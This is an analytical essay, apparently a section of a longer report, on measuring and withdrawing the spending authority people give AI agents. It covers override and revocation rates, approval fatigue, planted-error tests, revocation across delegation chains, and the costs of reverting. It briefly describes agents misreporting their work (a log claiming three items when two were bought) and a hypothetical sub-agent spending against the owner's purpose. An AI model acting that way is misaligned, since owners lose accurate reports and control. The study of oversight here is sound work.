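Returning a purchase counts as both an override and a reversal. Rejecting a basket before paying for it is only an override, because there is no purchase to reverse.

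Short mandates distort the revocation rate. Suppose an owner approves a hundred one-hour mandates in May, dislikes the results and never approves another. The owner has rejected the agent, but the revocation rate is zero because every mandate expired on its own. Where mandates are short, counting the owners who stop approving them would be more informative, although some will have stopped only because they had nothing to buy.

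The override rate depends on what counts as a decision. An agent that looks at fifty shops before buying from one could be counted as making one decision or fifty. Purchases are easier to count, but people return shoes that don't fit no matter who chose them, so an agent's reversal rate means little without the rate for similar purchases that people made themselves.

### Who could publish the rates

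Stripe already records something close to a revocation. Its system lets an agent give a shop a token for charging the customer's card, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, each token's record includes the reason it ended: the shop used up the amount, the token expired, the seller resolved it, or the issuer revoked it.

Calculating a revocation rate from these records would take some care. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent revokes the token, so a revocation might reflect a customer's change of mind or an AI company's suspicion of fraud. The agent also sets the token's maximum to match a single transaction. Revoking a token is therefore an override, because it stops one purchase but leaves the agent free to start another.

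Other companies hold other parts of the record. The companies that receive payment mandates under AP2, including the card networks, could count them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the customer's bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The agent's provider is best placed to count overrides, because it can see which baskets its users reject.

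Card networks can count disputed payments more easily than other reversals, but they can't easily tell which disputes involve agents. Visa and Mastercard have no separate dispute code for agents' purchases, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software. Even if they did, the count would include customers' regrets as well as agents' mistakes. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, notes that instructions to agents are often imprecise, so a customer who regrets a purchase can plausibly argue that the agent exceeded its authority. PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, so the same agent could have a different reversal rate on each.

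As of early December 2026, no payment network, bank or AI company appears to publish any of the three rates for agents' purchases. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) instead surveyed 5,241 consumers and 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates about how ready they were for shopping agents. The gap also exists outside AI. Dataful's *Year, Month and Bank wise UPI Autopay Registration Statistics* gives monthly figures for each bank on the automatic payments that people in India set up, including how many registrations succeeded and failed, but it doesn't list cancellations.

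### What programmers do with a coding agent

The best substitute comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from other companies' products built on Claude, where they could see only individual actions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and nobody read the transcripts.

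At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

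Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the AI, but have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This interpretation is reasonable and encouraging for revocable delegation, because it means people can still intervene as auto-approval rises. Anthropic acknowledges another possible explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

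The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the agent more than how users change. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Most people who distrusted the agent would have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Users may interrupt an agent even when it has done nothing wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. A company that reported all of these as overrides would exaggerate how often its users found fault with the agent.

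Coding is also a favorable case for testing human control. Anthropic notes that people can run, compare and review software before releasing it, whereas checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort. Nearly half of the actions in other companies' products were software engineering, while finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. A programmer at the screen can interrupt a 45-minute session, but the shoe buyer had left, and the agent signed for the order within 19 seconds.

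### Later figures and a new default

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. With a similar split in shopping, people would still decide to buy running shoes, but the agent would choose the shop and the brand. The agent would therefore make most of the choices that determine which companies get the money.

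An override rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per turn or per action. In the June figures, each instruction set off about ten actions on average. If that also held for the experienced users in the February study, interrupting 9% of turns would mean interrupting slightly under 1% of actions. Both figures leave out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. An agent that manages a company's purchasing overnight would probably have more in common with those sessions.

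In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans. If the same is true of spending, people may think more carefully about the terms of a mandate than about repeated requests to confirm purchases.

From 14 August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. Researchers can no longer treat a rise in unattended sessions as a sign of growing trust, because much of the rise will come from users who never changed the setting. Spending data would become hard to interpret for the same reason if a payment company made mandates the default.

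### Contented owners and captive owners

A low revocation rate could mean that owners are happy with their agents, that they can't manage without them, or that they can't work out how to revoke their access. Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026) describes a case that doesn't involve AI. India's central bank asked the operator of the country's instant-payment system to look into a rise in complaints about automatic payments, including from people who had trouble cancelling them. A count of successful cancellations alone would not distinguish some of these people from satisfied customers.

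Suppose owners revoke 2% of mandates each month, and both the revocable-delegation and loss-of-control readings predict that rate. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the rate is not evidence for either reading over the other. The invented numbers below show how two very different situations could produce the same rate.

| | Revocable delegation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who learn of a serious fault in a given month | 3% | 18% |
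| Of those, owners who revoke | 60% | 10% |
| Other owners who revoke | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Overall monthly revocation rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the left column, agents rarely fail and most owners dismiss the ones that do. In the right column, owners learn of faults six times as often and usually carry on. The overall rate conceals the difference, but the rate among owners who know of a fault reveals it:

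likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.10 = 6

If 60% of owners would revoke after a known fault under revocable delegation, and 10% would under loss of control, then seeing one randomly chosen owner revoke should move odds of 4 to 1 for revocable delegation to 24 to 1. This cuts the chance of loss of control from 20% to 4%. If that owner doesn't revoke, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, and the chance of loss of control rises to about 36%. Multiplying these ratios across a thousand owners affected by one fault would be a mistake, because they all have the same provider and cancellation screen. It is safer to compare the overall proportion who revoke with 60% and 10%.

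To run this test, a researcher would need a fault that owners had certainly heard about. For example, a provider might email everyone affected to admit that an update had made its agents overpay at certain shops for a month. The researcher could then compare the revocation rate among those owners with the rate among the provider's other customers, counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. How quickly a successful revocation stops the spending is a separate question. If few affected owners tried to revoke, the researcher would still need to find out why, since they may have held back because leaving is expensive or because the provider fixed the fault the day it emailed them.

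### Rubber-stamping and planted errors

The test above covers only faults that owners know about. An owner who approves every purchase without looking will override almost nothing, however badly the agent performs. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, lists this kind of rubber-stamping as one sign that people have lost power. The post suggests testing for it by sending the people in charge examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

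Anthropic ran a test of this kind before it changed Claude Code's default. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. This decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

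Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in this result, since it was about to replace manual approval with that check. The testers also had none of their own code or money at risk in the test environment, and people might check a request to spend $2,000 from their own account more carefully. But low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, because the stakes were the same throughout.

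People do better when they review finished work, though not well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

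In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own before approving the code, but often it was the wrong kind, such as rerunning an example that already worked. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but only if they thought of refunds. An override log would record all this checking as supervision.

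Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, whereas skill in Python did. So Anthropic's experienced users may interrupt more often without catching more of the defects that matter. Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that the effect of seeing a failure wears off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller.

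Tasks closer to shopping gave mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that uses websites. Only one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong. That participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and believed the agent's log, which listed three items, when the basket held only two. But ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer. Buying the right item seems easier to supervise than judging whether it is good value.

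The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a provider that adopted such a display could make reviews quicker and users happier without helping them catch more mistakes.

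These lapses matter because so many organisations depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing results can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise the work as it happens. That would be hard to do when an agent takes seconds to buy something.

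Planted errors can make an override rate much more informative. If owners override only faulty purchases, and spot real faults as often as planted ones, then:

share of purchases that are faulty = override rate / share of planted errors caught

The override rate alone doesn't show how well owners supervise an agent, because it also depends on how many errors the agent makes. Suppose owners override 1% of purchases. If they catch 90% of errors planted as a test, about 1.1% of purchases are faulty and owners stop nearly all of those. If they catch 14%, about 7% are faulty and most go through.

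A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* liked the idea of planting errors but thought it would miss some important failures. Testers tend to plant the mistakes they already expect. An organisation may also fail to act on a mistake its staff have correctly identified, because it is slow or worries about liability. For instance, a purchasing clerk who notices that an agent is overpaying a supplier might say nothing if their manager chose the agent.

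A better test would therefore follow each planted error until someone stopped the order or the payment was about to go out. Suppose staff notice 80% of planted overcharges and report half of those, and managers stop half of the reported orders. The company would block only 20% of the overcharges, but it would score 80% on a test that ended when someone noticed the error.

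## Whether authority can be withdrawn in time once agents hire other agents

Spending may continue after an owner revokes an agent's authority if that agent has hired others, because they may hold money, permissions or half-finished orders that the revocation doesn't immediately affect. The case for revocable delegation depends on the owner being able to stop these agents too, and soon enough to matter.

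### One instruction and three agents

Suppose the coffee shop in Mastercard's example gives a campaign agent $2,000 to advertise its opening on Saturday. The campaign agent hires a media agent to buy online advertising, and the media agent hires a placement agent to buy space on one ad exchange.

| Link | Money | Permissions | Purpose, as the next agent receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner to campaign agent | $2,000 | Buy design work and advertising, hire other agents | Bring local people to the opening |
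| Campaign agent to media agent | $1,200 | Buy online advertising, hire other agents | Show the advertisement to people in the city |
| Media agent to placement agent | $300 | Buy space on one exchange | Get 50,000 views by Friday |

The placement agent could meet its target by buying 50,000 cheap views in another country, because the last delegation left out the owner's wish for local customers. Every signature would be valid and every payment within its limit, but nobody who saw the advertisement could come to the opening. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which a seller can verify who acted, but the action no longer has much to do with what the owner authorised.

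Permissions can go wrong in the opposite way, by passing down the chain too freely. If the campaign agent shared its own payment credential, a digital key that proves its right to spend, the placement agent could spend the whole $2,000. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes software that sits between agents and the tools they use and enforces limits on each link. An agent can delegate authority only on terms at least as strict as its own. If the owner requires personal confirmation for a type of purchase, no agent further down can remove that requirement. The owner can also limit the length of the chain.

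In this design, every record includes the owner's stated purpose, so an auditor could later see that views from abroad did not help a local opening. The software could have blocked those views only if the owner had made location an explicit condition.

Someone also has to check the combined budget, because the media agent could give five agents $1,200 each without any single mandate exceeding its own. How budgets should work across a chain is one of the open questions in Racioppi's design, which is still under construction and has no test results. AP2 mandates would need similar rules before they could cover chains.

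### Which agents should lose their authority

On Wednesday the landlord postpones the opening, and the owner revokes the campaign agent's authority. The media and placement agents should lose theirs too, because they got it through the campaign agent. But if the owner's business partner had separately authorised the media agent to spend from the same account, both agents would still have valid authority from the partner.

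Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a general rule for such cases. They treat agents as points in a network G and delegations as arrows between them. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that can be reached from at least one trusted starting point, such as an owner, and the backslash means "except for". An agent therefore loses its authority only if every route to it went through e.

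Simpler rules can stop too many agents or too few. Cutting off every agent below the withdrawn link would stop the media agent against the partner's wishes. A system that covers only one company's agents could leave the placement agent running if another company operates it. Liu and colleagues compared these rules in 25 test cases built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In 13 of the cases, at least one agent had authority from several sources. On average, cutting off everything below wrongly stopped agents for 47% of the links, and covering only one company's agents missed some that should have stopped for 62%. Because the researchers controlled the workloads, these percentages are weak evidence of how often businesses would meet these problems, but they suggest that the problems arise easily. If a single provider ran all three agents, its system could cover them all, but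 the shop would then depend on that provider to stop them.

The partner will presumably want to cancel too, since the opening is off. If both revocations arrive together and the system handles them separately, each check may show that the media agent has another source of authority, so the system leaves it running. In randomly generated networks, handling simultaneous revocations separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The system can avoid this by removing all the withdrawn links before working out who still has authority.

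The rule also assumes that one source of authority is enough. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes group delegation, which requires several people to approve. If the shop required both partners' approval, either one's withdrawal should stop the campaign, but the formula above would give the wrong answer.

### What can still happen after a cancellation

The placement agent may have reserved advertising space on Tuesday, with payment due on Friday. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why an owner could still have to pay after seeing several signs that everything had stopped.

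| What the owner sees | What it establishes | What could still cost money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's system acknowledges the cancellation | It has received the request or tried to act on it | Work that other agents have already started |
| The agent's program ends | That program has stopped | Orders in another company's queue |
| The issuer revokes the agent's credential | The issuer no longer accepts that credential | Other credentials derived from it, and orders a seller has already accepted |

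If the campaign agent used its own credential to obtain a derived one for the media agent, revoking the first doesn't necessarily revoke the second. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which an agent's credential lapses unless the agent above it regularly proves that it is still running. Once the owner shuts down the campaign agent, the proofs stop and the credentials below it expire within a known time. But a network fault could also interrupt the proofs and halt a campaign that the owner wanted to continue.

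Zhu and Wang propose a more thorough procedure. The owner's system first retires the original authorisation, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each company that could complete a purchase then puts up a "fence" and rejects any later order that relies on the retired authorisation. The companies also compare records of the messages they have exchanged, because an order can be in transit when the queues at both ends are empty. A job may continue under another authorisation, such as the partner's, only if that authorisation is current and sufficient alone, and a signed record documents the switch.

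The procedure ends with one of three results: the old authority has ended, it hasn't, or nobody can tell. If a company offers no way to check its pending orders, the result stays unknown however long one waits. A previously scheduled action still went through in two test runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authorisation but had no fences. Two runs with fences blocked it. No outside payment company took part, so the tests support the procedure's logic but don't show that card networks or ad exchanges could carry it out.

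Even a successful stop doesn't undo payments that sellers accepted before they began blocking the agents, and it can leave work half done. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task in which the coding agent Kimi Code created 20 sub-agents. Eighteen were still working when time ran out and the system stopped them, but five of those had already written files to the shared workspace. An owner who stopped an advertising campaign partway through might similarly have paid for the space but have no advertisement to run.

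### How many payments can get through

Liu and colleagues leave the delivery of revocations to other systems, but they give a formula for the number of operations at risk while the news spreads:

exposure = v × (TTL + δ)

Here v is the rate of operations, TTL ("time to live") is the credential's lifetime, and δ is the propagation delay, the time a revocation takes to reach the systems that must act on it. For an agent that makes 10 payments a minute with a 60-minute credential, and a delay of 2 minutes, the exposure is

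10 × (60 + 2) = 620 payments

In the worst case, the agent renews its credential as usual just before news of the revocation arrives, so the two times add up and the new credential expires 62 minutes after the revocation. If sellers checked every payment against a list that was never more than 2 minutes out of date, only 20 payments could get through. Without such checks, a 5-minute credential would allow 70.

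The harm also depends on the size of the payments, since 620 of them come to $6.20 at one cent each and $1,860 at $3 each. The coffee shop can't lose more than what remains of its $2,000, as long as something enforces that total across the whole chain.

Hiring more agents can increase both the rate of payments and the time they continue after a revocation. Twenty agents working side by side, each making 10 payments a minute, could make 12,400 payments in 62 minutes. A longer chain could extend the time. If each of three agents in a chain could issue fresh 60-minute credentials until its own expired, the last credential might run out 182 minutes after the revocation, which would allow 1,820 payments at 10 a minute. Racioppi's rule that no mandate may outlast the one above it would bring that total back to 620.

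*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of operations a credential allows instead of its lifetime. An agent with a 20-payment credential has to request another after 20 payments, and the issuer refuses if the owner has revoked the agent's authority. At most 20 payments can therefore go through after revocation, however fast the agent works. In a simulation of an agent performing 100 operations per time step, a 60-step credential allowed 6,000 operations after revocation, compared with 50 for a 50-operation credential.

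The operation limit lost its advantage over ordinary expiry in Parakhin's simulation of a payment chain three levels deep, where agents worked much more slowly. It allowed an average of 32 unauthorised operations, compared with 30 under ordinary expiry, partly because the revocation came only 20 time steps before the credentials were due to expire. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so twenty agents with 20-payment credentials could make 400 payments in total.

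### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The formula measures time from when the owner revokes authority, but the owner may take much longer to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through software it owned and was entitled to switch off. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

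Knight's software split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. Before a new trading programme began, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight had also moved the counter that used to stop the function when an order was complete, so the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

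Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't act on them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software sending the orders. The system continued to trade while staff looked for the fault. In the process, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

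Nobody disputed Knight's right to disconnect the system, but according to the SEC, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, and the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. If the coffee shop's owner also took 45 minutes to react, the worst case would rise from 620 payments to 10 × (45 + 62) = 1,070.

The case involved conventional software, with no AI and no chain of separate companies, so we can't infer much from it about how often agents will fail. It is good evidence that an owner's right to stop a system doesn't prevent a very large loss. It doesn't support the loss-of-control reading, though, because Knight did stop the trading that morning, and an automatic cut-off tied to the account's limit could have stopped it much sooner. US rules already required brokers to have such controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action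 under those rules, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges.

### When the seller hasn't heard

A revocation that works technically may still leave the owner bound by a deal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from what the owner has told the agent, and it ends when the agent has notice of the revocation. Apparent authority comes from what the owner has led a seller to believe, and it lasts until the seller can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorised.

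Suppose the ad exchange holds a signed mandate from the coffee shop's owner that is valid until Friday. The owner revokes it on Wednesday, but nobody tells the exchange, and on Thursday the placement agent buys $300 of ad space. Under ordinary agency law, the exchange could probably hold the owner to the purchase. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that the owner is responsible for managing apparent authority. Without this protection for sellers, owners could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, and sellers would stop dealing with agents.

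It is less clear how this law applies to software. Riedl and Desai emphasise that an AI agent is not a legal agent, which must be a person who agrees to act for someone else. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to cover the loss, but software can't, so the loss has to fall on the owner, the seller or a company that supplied an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

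A long chain may weaken the seller's claim against the owner. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent. The seller must show that the supposed principal caused it to believe the agent had authority, and that it was harmed by reasonably relying on that belief. An exchange that had only the placement agent's word that it represented the coffee shop would therefore have a weak case against the shop. The case would be stronger if the exchange had seen a mandate in which the owner allowed the campaign agent to hire others. Broad permission to delegate is convenient, but it may commit the owner to deals with sellers the owner has never heard of.

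Faster notice of revocations would help with both the technical and the legal problem. A seller that could have checked a list of revoked mandates in a second, and didn't, would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority. Racioppi's software won't act when its information about revocations is too old, so late notice leads to a declined purchase instead of a disputed one. But the design doesn't yet cover revocations sent from one organisation to another, which is usually what a buyer and a seller would need. Riedl and Desai expect banks to be able to reverse many mistaken card purchases afterwards.

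Legally, an owner also can't revoke some kinds of authority at will. If the coffee shop had borrowed money for the campaign and given the lender a power over its account as security, the owner normally couldn't withdraw that power.

### How long delegation chains are

Nobody appears to have published figures on how long delegation chains are in commerce or whether they are getting longer. The closest data, mainly from coding and accounting, measure how many agents a system creates rather than how many links separate the last agent from the owner.

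In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a set of accounting tests, AI models created sub-agents in 12% to 89% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 created the most, at 4.9 per task. The models that delegated most didn't consistently benefit, and the paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' own tendencies. Delegation could therefore rise because a provider releases a new model, even if no owner decides to delegate more. Task difficulty also matters. Li and colleagues found that coding agents created more sub-agents for harder tasks.

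Developers often keep chains of agents short on purpose. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) surveyed 70 agent projects and found that 30% had no way to create further agents, while about 13% had designs that could allow several levels. Several projects that seemed to allow deep chains had limits in their code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, disables the tools for creating agents once it reaches a maximum depth. Developers could raise such limits later, perhaps by changing a single setting.

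These sub-agents are also easier to stop than the coffee shop's three agents, because they usually run inside one system under one operator. Payment records offer a little evidence about chains between separate parties. Up to June 2026, x402 payments on the Base blockchain rarely passed through a series of intermediaries. This is consistent with chains being short, but agents can also pass on authority without paying one another.

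Auditors could check whether chains of agents are lengthening by tracing a sample of purchases each month and recording how many links separate the owner from the payment, and how many of those links cross from one company to another. They could also revoke test mandates and time how long payments continue. The timing would be more useful, since an owner has more control over a ten-link chain that stops within a minute than over a two-link chain that keeps paying for an hour.

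## What it costs an owner to take spending authority back

An owner who could stop an agent within a minute may still keep it running because stopping it would hurt the business too much. A company whose agent has chosen its suppliers for five years would need someone else to do the job the next morning, while its competitors' agents kept buying.

### What the owner would have to pay for

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent places 2,000 orders a month, worth $1 million in total, and the owner decides to give the job back to employees. The amounts below are invented.

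| Part of the cost | What happens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Slower decisions | Staff spend ten minutes on each order, at $30 an hour | $10,000 a month |
| Dearer decisions | Staff pay 1% more on average than the agent did | $10,000 a month |
| Contracts that assume automated replies | Suppliers end a discount for orders confirmed within seconds | $5,000 a month |
| Switching | The firm moves its price histories and preferences out of the provider's system | $20,000 once |
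| Lost staff and skills | The firm recruits and trains two buyers | $40,000 once |
| Rivals who keep their agents | Some customers leave for cheaper or faster competitors | Unknown |

If the firm also saves $5,000 a month in fees for the agent, then before counting any lost customers:

cost over n months = one-off costs + n × (extra monthly costs − fees saved)

$60,000 + 12 × ($25,000 − $5,000) = $300,000 in the first year

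Some of the cost depends on preparation. A firm that kept one human buyer in practice would have less retraining to do, and a firm that read its contracts before signing might have refused terms that only software can meet. Switching to another provider's agent can be much cheaper than giving up agents altogether, because the owner pays for the switch but avoids most of the other costs.

Only the last row depends on what other firms do. If every wholesaler went back to human buyers in the same week, none would lose customers to a faster rival.

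### Two firms that would both rather stop

A simple game shows how much the last row can matter. Two firms each decide whether to let agents keep spending or to revoke the agents' authority. The payoffs are again invented, and firm A's is listed first.

| | Firm B delegates | Firm B revokes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delegates | 4, 4 | 7, 1 |
| Firm A revokes | 1, 7 | 5, 5 |

Both firms might do better without agents if, for example, the agents mostly bid against each other for the same advertising space and pushed up its price. But if firm B keeps its agent, firm A gets 4 by keeping its own and 1 by revoking. If firm B revokes, firm A gets 7 by keeping its agent and 5 by revoking. Firm A therefore does better by keeping its agent whatever firm B does, and the same is true of firm B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they get 4 each when they could have had 5 each by both revoking. A promise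 to revoke together doesn't help by itself, because either firm could gain 2 by breaking it.

A firm that revokes its agent's spending authority gets a payoff of 5 if its rival does the same and 1 if the rival doesn't. The firm's own switching and retraining costs are the same either way, so the rival's agent accounts for the whole difference of 4. The table shows which changes would remove the trap.

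| Change | New payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A firm gains less by delegating alone | 7 becomes 4.5 | Joint revocation lasts once the firms reach it, but neither will go first |
| Revoking alone costs less | 1 becomes 4.5 | One firm revokes and the other keeps its agent |
| Both of these | 7 and 1 both become 4.5 | Each firm revokes whatever the other does |
| The state charges every delegating firm 3.5 | 4 becomes 0.5, and 7 becomes 3.5 | Each firm revokes whatever the other does |
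| Agents become more useful when both firms have them | 4 becomes 6 | Both keep their agents and are glad to |

No firm revokes in either the last row or the original game, so an observer who knew only that could not tell a trap from a good product. Asking the firms whether they would support a rule that applied to all of them would be more informative, since firms in the trap should say yes.

The firms might also escape by dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose they agree to withdraw their agents, and each threatens to bring its own back for good if the other does. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 7 once and 4 in every later month, compared with 5 a month for keeping it. The agreement holds if each firm values next month's payoff at least (7 − 5)/(7 − 4), or two-thirds, as much as this month's. Such an agreement is plausible between two firms that can watch each other, but much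 less so among two hundred that can hide their agents. Competition authorities might also object to a pact between rivals.

### One owner, an industry and the state

One owner, a whole industry and the state therefore differ in their ability to revoke an AI's spending authority. In the original game, neither firm can revoke alone without losing out. The industry can revoke if its members find a way to bind one another, and the state can bring about revocation with a charge of more than 3.

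A system can also be easy for each owner to give up but hard for a government to withdraw from everyone. Any household can stop using its shopping agent, but a government that wanted to withdraw all of them would have to deal with software on millions of devices, some of it supplied from abroad. Governments may also hesitate to act if each fears that foreign firms will keep their agents.

Much of the disagreement between the revocable-delegation and loss-of-control readings seems to come from confusing an owner's right to take back spending authority with the consequences of doing so. A mandate that expires in an hour is good evidence that an owner has that right. The argument about competitive pressure concerns what happens to an owner who uses it while others don't, so both readings could be correct about the same industry.

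### Firms that took work back from AI

Quite a lot of firms have taken work back from AI, mainly in customer service and quality control, which few would do if a firm that revoked alone usually lost as much as it does in the game. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) reports a survey by Careerminds, a career-transition company, of 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. Among firms that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6% had since refilled more than half of them, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. More than half of the firms started rehiring within six months. In a survey by the staffing company Robert Half, 32% had restored the same or similar jobs, close to the "roughly a third" in TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

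These figures call for some caution because, as Bussewitz (2026) notes in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, firms don't always publicise reversals, so it is hard to know how common they are. The surveys also don't show whether the firms that didn't rehire were satisfied or couldn't afford to go back.

The best-known reversal, at the Swedish payments company Klarna, was smaller than its reputation suggests. Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. But *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new freelance service had two agents at that point, and that a spokesperson said the company was "very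 much still AI-first".

By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna's chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Customer service and operations cost Klarna $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. The number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%, and the extra $8 million can't simply be read as the price of bringing people back. Klarna took back so little from the chatbot that its case provides almost no evidence of what a full withdrawal would cost. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced an assistant that finds products and buys them for customers, a move toward giving AI more authority.

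Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts more completely and probably more cheaply. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a voice bot. Within weeks, Information Age reported, the bank called the cuts an error, apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. Their union said calls had been increasing and managers had been offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The bank could undo the decision easily because it still employed the workers.

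Taking spending authority back seems to get harder the longer an owner waits. Huxiu describes Syndio, a maker of pay software, which laid people off in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Some of the employees it most wanted to keep then resigned over the next few months. By August it was advertising jobs again, and it rehired an economist it had dismissed in May. Bussewitz reports that people willing to return to employers that laid them off are asking for more money, though Huxiu also mentions a worker who came back after six weeks for 40% less. The pay needed to regain staff evidently depends on whether the employer or the worker needs the other more.

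Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford hired 350 veterans over three years, some of them former employees and others from suppliers, to train junior engineers and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and a vice president admitted that the company had "mistakenly" expected too much from AI alone (Quartz, 2026). It is unclear how much of the recall bill was due to that mistake. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes one news account of the case as complementary information because the account gave no sign that the AI had malfunctioned. Ford also kept its AI inspection system, which has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, and rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands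 in a survey of new-car quality.

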